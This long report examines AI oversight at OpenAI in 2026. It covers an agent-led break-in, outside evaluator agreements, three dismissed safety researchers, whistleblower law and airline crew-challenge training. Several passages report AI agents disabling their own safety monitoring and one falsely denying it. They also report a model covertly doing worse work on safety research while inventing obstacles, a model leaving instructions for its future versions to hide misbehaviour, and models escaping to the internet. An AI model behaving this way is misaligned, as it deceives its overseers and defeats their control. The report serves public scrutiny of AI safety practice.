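The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts, most of which were extremely long, so they handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one wrote a summary that did not make clear that the agent it described had behaved deceptively. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

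OpenAI has the same problem every day on a much larger scale. It responded to the July incident mainly by adding more AI monitoring, and it is hard to see what else could keep up with thousands of agents. But this means relying on AI to check the same kind of system.

In two cases that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October, agents weakened the company's safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission to do so, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

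In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, which is more troubling than a visible failure. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on the "safety" tasks and about 16% on the "capability" tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

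The drop was associated with ethical doubts that the model expressed. Some of the tasks were unpleasant, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The researchers would then have known they had a problem, whereas covert poor work could have led them to believe that a safety method itself did not work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

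A lack of alerts from a monitor is therefore hard to interpret. The agents may have behaved well, but the monitor may also have missed something, an agent may have weakened it, or a model that helped build it may have done a poor job. The last possibility is becoming more important. Transformer reported that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months.

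People can reduce this risk by keeping control of the monitors' settings themselves and by using several different kinds of check. For example, security monitoring exposed the July break-in by picking up odd use of credentials, which does not require anyone to judge a model's intentions. But the alert came late, and this kind of check would not have caught a model doing bad research.

Outsiders can also try to defeat the monitors. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to do this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page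 report, and the public got a broad summary. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

### Why Apollo wanted to be inside earlier

Outside evaluators have usually seen a model only at the end of its development, shortly before release. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that researchers at Apollo, which tests whether models deceive or sabotage, and many others think this is too late. It says they also think outsiders permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face incident in July.

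The first half of the argument is very strong. The model that led the attack was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so an evaluator waiting for a finished product would never have received it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, did go through outside testing. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June, after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the text. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's assessment of Sol under 9 July, the day after the agents in OpenAI's tests set up their second message board. Evaluators who study one model in their own test environment have little chance of finding out what hundreds of agents will do when they discover one another inside a company's network. Alex Mallen of Redwood said more generally in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult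 to make sure evaluators can learn much from their results beyond the specific settings they tested.

METR had warned about this in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which compared testing before release to crash tests for cars. Crash tests make sense when the main risk is to the customer.

It is less clear that embedded outsiders would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own staff saw the early signs in May, and an outsider who saw them might also have failed to reach the right person. It would have helped that the outsider had no project to protect and no other duties. But OpenAI could have stopped the attack more easily by running the monitors it already had. An embedded evaluator might have asked why the monitors were off, if the agreement allowed questions about that set of tests.

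Outside testing also creates risks. OpenAI disclosed that two of its testing partners had found separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during the partners' own hacking tests. The partners identified the problem, which is a reason to use them, but their tests also gave the models more places to escape from.

### "Employee-like access"

On 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. Later that month, executives of OpenAI and five other companies signed a White House document promising to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

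Apollo published the most detailed terms. It will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, and will study subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, listed the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
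- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These claims are worth testing because evidence could show that they are false. OpenAI has already published some awkward evidence. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

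Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It will see code, data and unfinished model versions relevant to the four claims, for agreed models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons, to protect its intellectual property or when providing it is technically infeasible.

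The rules on interviewing employees are tighter. OpenAI chooses the staff whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

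OpenAI has a reasonable case for the confirmation rule, since employees can be wrong about work outside their own team. But the rule about approaches would discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. If someone on the team that saw the message board in May had wanted to tell an outsider about it, and wasn't on the approved list, then under these terms OpenAI would have learned of the approach before the outsider heard the details.

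The other three organisations have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. It has also provisionally agreed to another METR test of its monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

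Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models, but it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it would leave Goodfire in a poor position to judge models it had helped to fix.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to bring them in voluntarily, but he concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its White House commitments without mentioning the pledge, which he took as a sign that the company was backing away from it. Tomek Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". He was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the July incident, and is one of three safety researchers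 the company has since dismissed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's employees use to talk to one another.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

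Mowshowitz is right about the wording of the pledge. Access that excludes Slack and allows conversations only with approved colleagues is not employee-like, and METR had obtained broader terms from Anthropic a month earlier. But OpenAI's description of this arrangement as a first phase is more plausible than its critics allow. In the summer, it extended a two-day visit to six days and supplied four times as many transcripts when the investigators showed that they needed them. Apollo's right to discuss redactions also improves on the terms of the summer's monitoring review.

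A larger gap is that none of the four tasks, as OpenAI described them, covers how its managers respond to warnings. METR might find misbehaviour that the monitors missed, and Apollo might show that training encouraged it, but neither has a clear mandate to ask why a team's observation in May did not reach the people who restarted the tests in July. OpenAI could make its promise of later phases easier to believe by adding that question to the next phase and letting assessors talk to any willing employee.

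## Three dismissed OpenAI researchers: staff as a check on their own company

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. They believe the company punished them for pressing safety concerns and working closely with outside researchers. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but the answer matters to anyone at OpenAI who may have to talk to an evaluator.

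### From a proposal about monitoring to three dismissals

Korbak was on OpenAI's safety team, while Wang and Balesni worked on alignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. They ranked well below the executives who make safety decisions, but they were leading experts on preserving the ability to read a model's chain of thought. In a 2025 paper that Balesni and Korbak led and Wang co-authored, they argued that companies should preserve this ability.

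By the summer of 2026 they feared that new model designs would take that ability away. A model that reasons for longer without writing down its steps may be more capable but leaves a monitor less to read. The Wall Street Journal reported what happened next in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

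Greenblatt was also one of the three outsiders investigating the break-in. Korbak wrote to him through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The dispute then developed quickly:

- **1 September:** The technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused".
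- **10 and 11 September:** Balesni wrote on X that he thought AI more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Axadle's *OpenAI Fires Three Staffers Over Mishandling of Sensitive Information* gives the dates.
- **Later in September:** OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Officers saw that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically.
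- **1 October:** About a week after those meetings, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The date comes from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.
- **8 October:** The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. OpenAI replied publicly the next day.
- **29 October:** Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals and asked for answers by 13 November.

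Each of the three reports a different explanation from the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

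Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the company's actual objection unclear.

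### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three addressed their letter to board members and to several safety bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its public commitment to embed outside safety auditors, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon it.
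- It should preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models.
- It should keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

The dismissed researchers also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi). They denied being the source of The Information's article and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

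OpenAI replied that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. It said it had not dismissed them for raising concerns and never dismissed anyone for that. It agreed with their recommendations and had told staff so in an internal memo the day before the letter became public, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

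Both sides accept that the three had argued forcefully for safety, that OpenAI was looking for a leak, and that Signal and disappearing messages came up in the investigation. They disagree about whether the three broke the rules and why OpenAI dismissed them. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It has not said publicly what information was involved, who received it or which rules it believes they broke.

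An employer can have good legal and ethical reasons not to discuss former staff, as thezvi acknowledged despite being sceptical of OpenAI's account. Those reasons are a weaker explanation for why the three received nothing in writing, if that is what happened. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI said that using Signal was unapproved but not the only reason for the dismissals. Whatever the motive for deleting the messages, the facts are harder to establish without them, because they might have cleared the researchers or supported the accusation.

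The dismissals may have had a cause other than retaliation or serious misconduct. Balesni said part of him hoped that the cause was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute two years earlier. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He sent it to some board members later that year, after a hacker had taken details of GPT-4, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

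In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the official reason for his dismissal was that he had shared a document, which he described as harmless brainstorming, with three outside researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he also says OpenAI told him that the security memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. In July OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security.

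In both cases a safety researcher had gone to the board or a board member and had also shared work with outsiders, and OpenAI based the dismissal on the sharing. Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more closely, while the three in 2026 wanted outsiders to see more, so a preference for openness alone can't explain the dismissals. Both cases are consistent with OpenAI punishing staff for going around management, but also with it enforcing its information rules strictly, even against people whose views it respects.

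### Outside evaluators need inside guides

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to know what to ask for. An insider can tell an evaluator that a second set of logs exists, that a test ran without its usual monitor, or that a colleague on another team saw something odd. Without that help, an evaluator may never ask the important question, even if the company answers all the others truthfully.

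Korbak was in a position to give such help. He says he also argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Both concerns were reasonable, and a company needs people to argue for each.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, he has a stake in the dispute, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it in public. But the fear would be rational whichever side is right about the dismissals, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. The safest course is to say less. A cautious employee in Korbak's old job might answer only the question asked, in an approved channel, with a manager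 copied in. Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

Clear rules would reduce the problem even if they were strict. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's embedded team and names the subjects that are off limits, including model architectures, so employees can tell in advance whether a conversation is allowed. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo is also clear, but it lets Apollo interview only staff OpenAI has chosen. This protects the chosen employees but gives everyone else a reason to stay silent.

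### The case for secrecy

OpenAI has enemies and valuable secrets. On 13 October federal agents arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express, outside security researchers used a rival's AI model in July to break into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach some internal systems. In January a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for China. If OpenAI suspected that details of a new model design had leaked, it could hardly ignore the possibility.

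Secrecy can also serve safety. Pachocki feared that the reporting on Astra would set off an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a technique makes models both stronger and harder to monitor, publishing it could spread the designs that Balesni and Greenblatt wanted companies to avoid.

An evaluator can't judge whether a model's reasoning is readable without knowing something about its design, so in this case the most commercially valuable information is also central to the safety question. Anthropic's usual exclusion of architectures creates the same problem.

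OpenAI also relied heavily on trust because it kept most of its code in one repository, where many employees could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it now holds much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls. Tighter access should make it easier to let safety staff talk to outsiders, because the staff would know fewer secrets that they might reveal by accident. It would also make them less likely to come across a problem in somebody else's project.

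### Challenges from many employees at once

OpenAI's staff had apparently tried to prevent something like the Hugging Face break-in. Two employees warned executives months beforehand that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, the House Democrats wrote, citing The New York Times. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to The Next Web's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026). The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter. If the lawmakers' account is right, the employees had the expertise and the access, and reached the right people, but had no power to make them act.

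A warning from two people is easy to ignore, but employees have also acted in large numbers. In July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, that is, to slow the most advanced work so that safety research can catch up. Wang, who coined "pacing" in this sense, counted 1,386 signatures and guessed they were 8–10% of all frontier-company employees, which would imply a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

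Altman and Amodei endorsed pacing in September, after the petition and two other events. In late August, METR and Redwood published their report on the break-in. Days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher alarmed by the report, resigned with a public warning that spread widely. The petition may have contributed to the executives' endorsements, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the report and the resignation. Korbak had helped the investigators produce the report, so at least one of the dismissed researchers probably influenced the debate more through an outside check than through an internal one.

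The pacing petition had far less force than the letter that nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed in 2023, when they had jobs waiting for them at Microsoft. On average, a minority of staff at each company signed the petition, and they were asking a government to act. But their request could reduce the value of their own shares, so their sincerity is easier to believe.

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the companies had found these models hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

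"Many" is vague, and unhappy employees may be more willing to talk to journalists. But these people work with models that almost no outsider has seen. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The worst incidents with its Mythos Preview happened in internal use, which supports that last point.

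### Reporting channels inside the companies

Employees had asked for better ways to raise concerns well before these events. In 2024 OpenAI was criticised for exit agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of share grants, and Altman dropped the threat (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI researchers and two current and former Google DeepMind employees published a letter called "Right to Warn" (VentureBeat, *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They made four requests, including an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

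OpenAI has an anonymous integrity hotline, and in October 2024 it published a Raising Concerns Policy that forbids retaliation. In its Preparedness Framework, it tells employees to use that policy if they suspect a breach of the framework. In its safety policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised staff a way to complain anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a way to reach the board if the complaint was about that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Google DeepMind's staff can use Google's general ethics and compliance helpline, which accepts anonymous reports about breaches of the company's code of conduct.

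These channels suit an employee who has seen someone break a rule. They are less useful for an argument like Balesni's, that the company should not adopt a particular model design, because adopting it may not break any rule. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small field. If only four people know about a test, the managers who receive a complaint about it can probably guess who wrote it.

### What the law protects

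California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, contains the most specific protection for AI company staff. Several broader laws also apply:

| Law | Who it covers | Concerns it covers | Where employees can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's AI safety rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem |
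| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in the state | Suspected breaches of any law or regulation | Government bodies, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of companies with publicly traded shares | Suspected fraud on investors and related offences | Supervisors, federal agencies or Congress |
| The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers in Britain, including Google DeepMind's London staff | Crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety | The employer or designated regulators, and others only under stricter conditions |
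| The EU's whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Internal channels or public authorities, and the public under stricter conditions |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who warned that tests lacked proper monitoring might struggle to show a danger of that size. The employee would have a better case if the inadequate monitoring also violated the company's published safety framework, because SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks.

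Those developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. That would force a company to produce evidence that it can otherwise keep private.

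None of these laws ordinarily protects an employee who takes a concern to a private evaluator such as METR. Balesni, Korbak and Wang may well count as covered employees under SB 53, which could protect what they told their managers about a catastrophic risk but would not ordinarily protect their conversations with Greenblatt. The laws still do not include the independent organisation that the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for in 2024 among the protected recipients, even though companies now invite such organisations in and governments praise the companies for doing so. Legislators could close this gap by protecting staff who speak to an evaluator their company has appointed, within agreed limits on what they may reveal.

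### A right to object, but no duty

No frontier AI company is known to give junior staff a formal duty to challenge its safety team. Employees may object, and OpenAI lets them ask for a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The nearest thing to an assigned challenger is Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, which criticises the company's risk reports. A new engineer outside that team who doubts its conclusion has no comparable duty.

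When speaking up is optional, the person who does it stands out. Balesni, Korbak and Wang were unusually outspoken, and their colleagues could easily connect that with their dismissal, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. If the company required a few junior employees to write down the strongest case against each major safety decision, objecting would be part of their job, and a manager would have to explain why an objection was missing. Airlines tried something similar with co-pilots, who had often noticed a captain's mistake and said too little.

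## Airline cockpits: juniors trained to challenge their captain

United Airlines flight 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978. The first officer (co-pilot) and the flight engineer brought up the fuel several times in the last half-hour, but neither told the captain plainly that he had to land at once. Airlines have since spent more than four decades training junior crew to challenge captains. Cockpit voice recorders preserve what crews say before a crash, so aviation probably has better evidence on junior challengers than any AI company does.

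### Flight 173

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, reconstructed the flight in *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). When the crew lowered the landing gear, they felt a jolt, and the lights that confirm the main wheels are locked did not come on. The captain circled at 5,000 feet while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The plane had about 13,300 pounds of fuel when it began circling and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it could stay up for roughly an hour.

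Almost 40 minutes in, the captain asked for landing figures based on another 15 minutes in the air. The engineer answered, "Not enough. Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." The captain kept preparing and later sent him to check on the cabin. When the engineer came back, he reported that they had about 3,000 pounds of fuel "and that's it", and the captain replied with instructions in case the landing gear collapsed. A few minutes later the first officer said they were losing an engine, and the captain asked, "Why?" The plane crashed in a suburb about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people, including the engineer.

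The NTSB put most of the blame on the captain, who had neither monitored the fuel properly nor responded to his crew's remarks about it. It also faulted the other two crew members for either not grasping how serious the shortage was or not getting their concern across. It didn't determine which, and the two failures need different remedies, because assertiveness training doesn't help a junior who hasn't understood the danger. The engineer told the captain how many pounds of fuel were left but never how many minutes of flight that allowed, and the first officer expressed no direct view until an engine had failed.

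The fuel gauges were accurate, and the captain could see them. United's manual already required any crew member who noticed a departure from safe practice to advise the captain immediately. But the NTSB thought a captain's stature and manner could put subtle pressure on juniors to go along with him. It asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to have airlines teach captains the merits of participative management and teach the rest of the crew assertiveness.

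### Thirty-seven accidents

Flight 173 is one of 37 accidents in the NTSB's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994). The study covered every accident between 1978 and 1990 that the agency had investigated in depth and in which it had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. From the investigation records, the study listed 302 separate errors.

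One pilot normally flies while the other monitors, and captains and first officers usually take turns. In 31 of the 37 accidents, someone in the cockpit failed to catch or challenge a colleague's error. First officers made 54 of the 70 such failures. Of the 70, 53 involved an error that the NTSB had named as a cause of the accident.

Bad decisions were the hardest errors to challenge. They made up 22% of the errors that a colleague might have caught, but 40% of those that nobody challenged. Usually the captain had failed to do something, such as abandon a poor landing approach. The NTSB suggested that a first officer can point out a forgotten switch without giving offence, but questioning a decision may look like an attack on the captain's authority. And when the captain's mistake is to do nothing, there is no particular moment to object, so a junior can keep waiting in the hope that the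 captain will act.

The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents (81%), although captains fly only about half of ordinary flights. That could be because first officers find it harder to correct a captain than captains do to correct a first officer. But captains also tend to take the controls in bad weather, and they usually steer on the ground. The NTSB set aside 22 accidents in which such circumstances might have mattered and found that the captain had been flying in 13 of the other 15, but it declined to draw any conclusion from the pattern.

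The NTSB was right to be cautious, because a study of accidents alone can't show how often junior crew catch mistakes. When a first officer speaks up in time and the captain listens, there is usually no accident to study. Without a comparable sample of safe flights, nobody can say how many crashes such challenges prevent, or whether crews that crash are worse at challenging than other crews. The NTSB had also picked accidents in which it had already faulted the crew, so it was bound to find many crew errors. And it couldn't tell from the records whether a silent first officer had missed the error or noticed it and kept quiet.

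### How crews learn to challenge

The training that followed flight 173 is now called crew resource management (CRM). United launched the first programme in 1981. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* reports that it borrowed heavily from corporate management courses, with psychological tests and games unrelated to flying, and that pilots dismissed it as "charm school". Later versions dealt more with flying, included flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff, and built the lessons into checklists and technical training. Fifteen years after the Portland crash, the NTSB was still asking the FAA to make a full programme compulsory.

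In the classroom, crews learn three principles that the NTSB's 1994 study calls inquiry, advocacy and assertion. Many airlines turn these into a ladder of steps, so that a junior whose first remark gets no response knows what to do next. A common version has four steps, which the first officer of flight 173 might have used like this:

- **Probe:** ask how many minutes the remaining fuel will last.
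- **Alert:** say that at this rate the engines will stop in about 20 minutes.
- **Challenge:** tell the captain that they must turn towards the airport now.
- **Emergency:** if the captain still does not respond, take the controls and turn.

Crews may also learn increasingly strong set phrases, such as "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "this is unsafe". A junior then doesn't have to think up a polite way to contradict the captain during an emergency, and the captain knows the words are a warning. On flight 173, the captain could have taken the first officer's questions about fuel as routine.

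Captains learn to invite challenges, usually in the briefing before a flight, and to respond to them well. The invitation matters because crew members are often strangers to each other. Of the 15 accidents for which the NTSB knew how long the two pilots had worked together, 11 happened on their first day as a pair. By comparison, first days made up about 7% of crew days at one of the two airlines that supplied figures and about 30% at the other.

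Crews then practise in a simulator. If a crew flies the exercise perfectly, the monitoring pilot has nothing to challenge, so the NTSB proposed that the flying pilot sometimes make a deliberate mistake. It recognised that pilots might carry bad habits back to real flights, but thought the practice was worth the risk. It also wanted captains to practise receiving challenges as well as giving them.

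### Better attitudes, but perhaps not fewer accidents

Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in *Team Training In The Skies* (2001). Trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour as intended, but the reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer. A second review, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), examined 28 accounts from aviation and other fields that had copied the training, including medicine and nuclear power. The results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the effect on safety was still unknown. *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, by O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, later combined 16 studies and found some large effects, but it measured reactions, attitudes, knowledge and behaviour rather than accidents.

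In *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (2012), O'Connor, Jones and colleagues analysed more than 51,000 survey responses from US naval aviators, and about 83% agreed that the training was helping performance and safety. But the researchers found no good evidence that it affected the rate of mishaps between 1997 and 2007. They had no untrained group for comparison, because every naval aviator has to take the training. Of two earlier studies of the Navy, one reported fewer mishaps due to crew error and the other reported no effect.

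The training may still work. Accidents are so rare that even a real improvement is hard to detect, and pilots' performance was a partial cause of only about 30% of the major-airline accidents that the NTSB investigated in detail from 1983 to 1995, according to *Human Factors*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Passenger deaths on US airlines fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, while CRM was spreading, but aircraft and procedures were changing too.

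In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) coded cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. They found that someone in the crew had raised a hazard in all but two. Crew members paid less attention to warnings from juniors than from captains, and crews whose concerns met a poor response raised fewer concerns. On one cargo flight, an engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew were looking for a light on the ground, and the plane stalled and crashed.

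This can be consistent with the NTSB's finding that crews failed to challenge errors in 31 of 37 accidents, because Noort and colleagues counted any mention of a hazard, while the NTSB counted each error that went unchallenged. Flight 173 fits both counts, since the crew mentioned the fuel but let the captain go on circling. Noort and colleagues use a moment from that flight as an example of a warning that got an immediate response. When the engines were already failing, the first officer said that they could not reach any airport, and the captain told him to declare an emergency.

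After 1981, crews in the transcripts responded better to warnings but spent a smaller share of the conversation giving them. Perhaps juniors no longer had to repeat themselves. Flights on which a warning worked would also have been missing from the sample because they did not crash. The changes appeared mainly at airlines from countries where people are less deferential to authority. But Noort and colleagues had no recordings of normal flights and used 1981 as the starting date for CRM at every airline, so they can't show that CRM caused the changes.

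Crews stay silent more often in ordinary work. Bienefeld and Grote surveyed 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew for *Silence That May Kill* (2012). Respondents said they had kept quiet in half of the situations in which they might have spoken up. First officers and pursers (the heads of the cabin crew) were silent most often. The main reasons were fear of damaging a relationship, fear of punishment, and pressure to keep the operation moving. People may misremember such episodes, and most were presumably much less dangerous than the last minutes before a crash. Still, the survey came three decades after United's first course, so training had not removed the fear.

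### The captain keeps the last word

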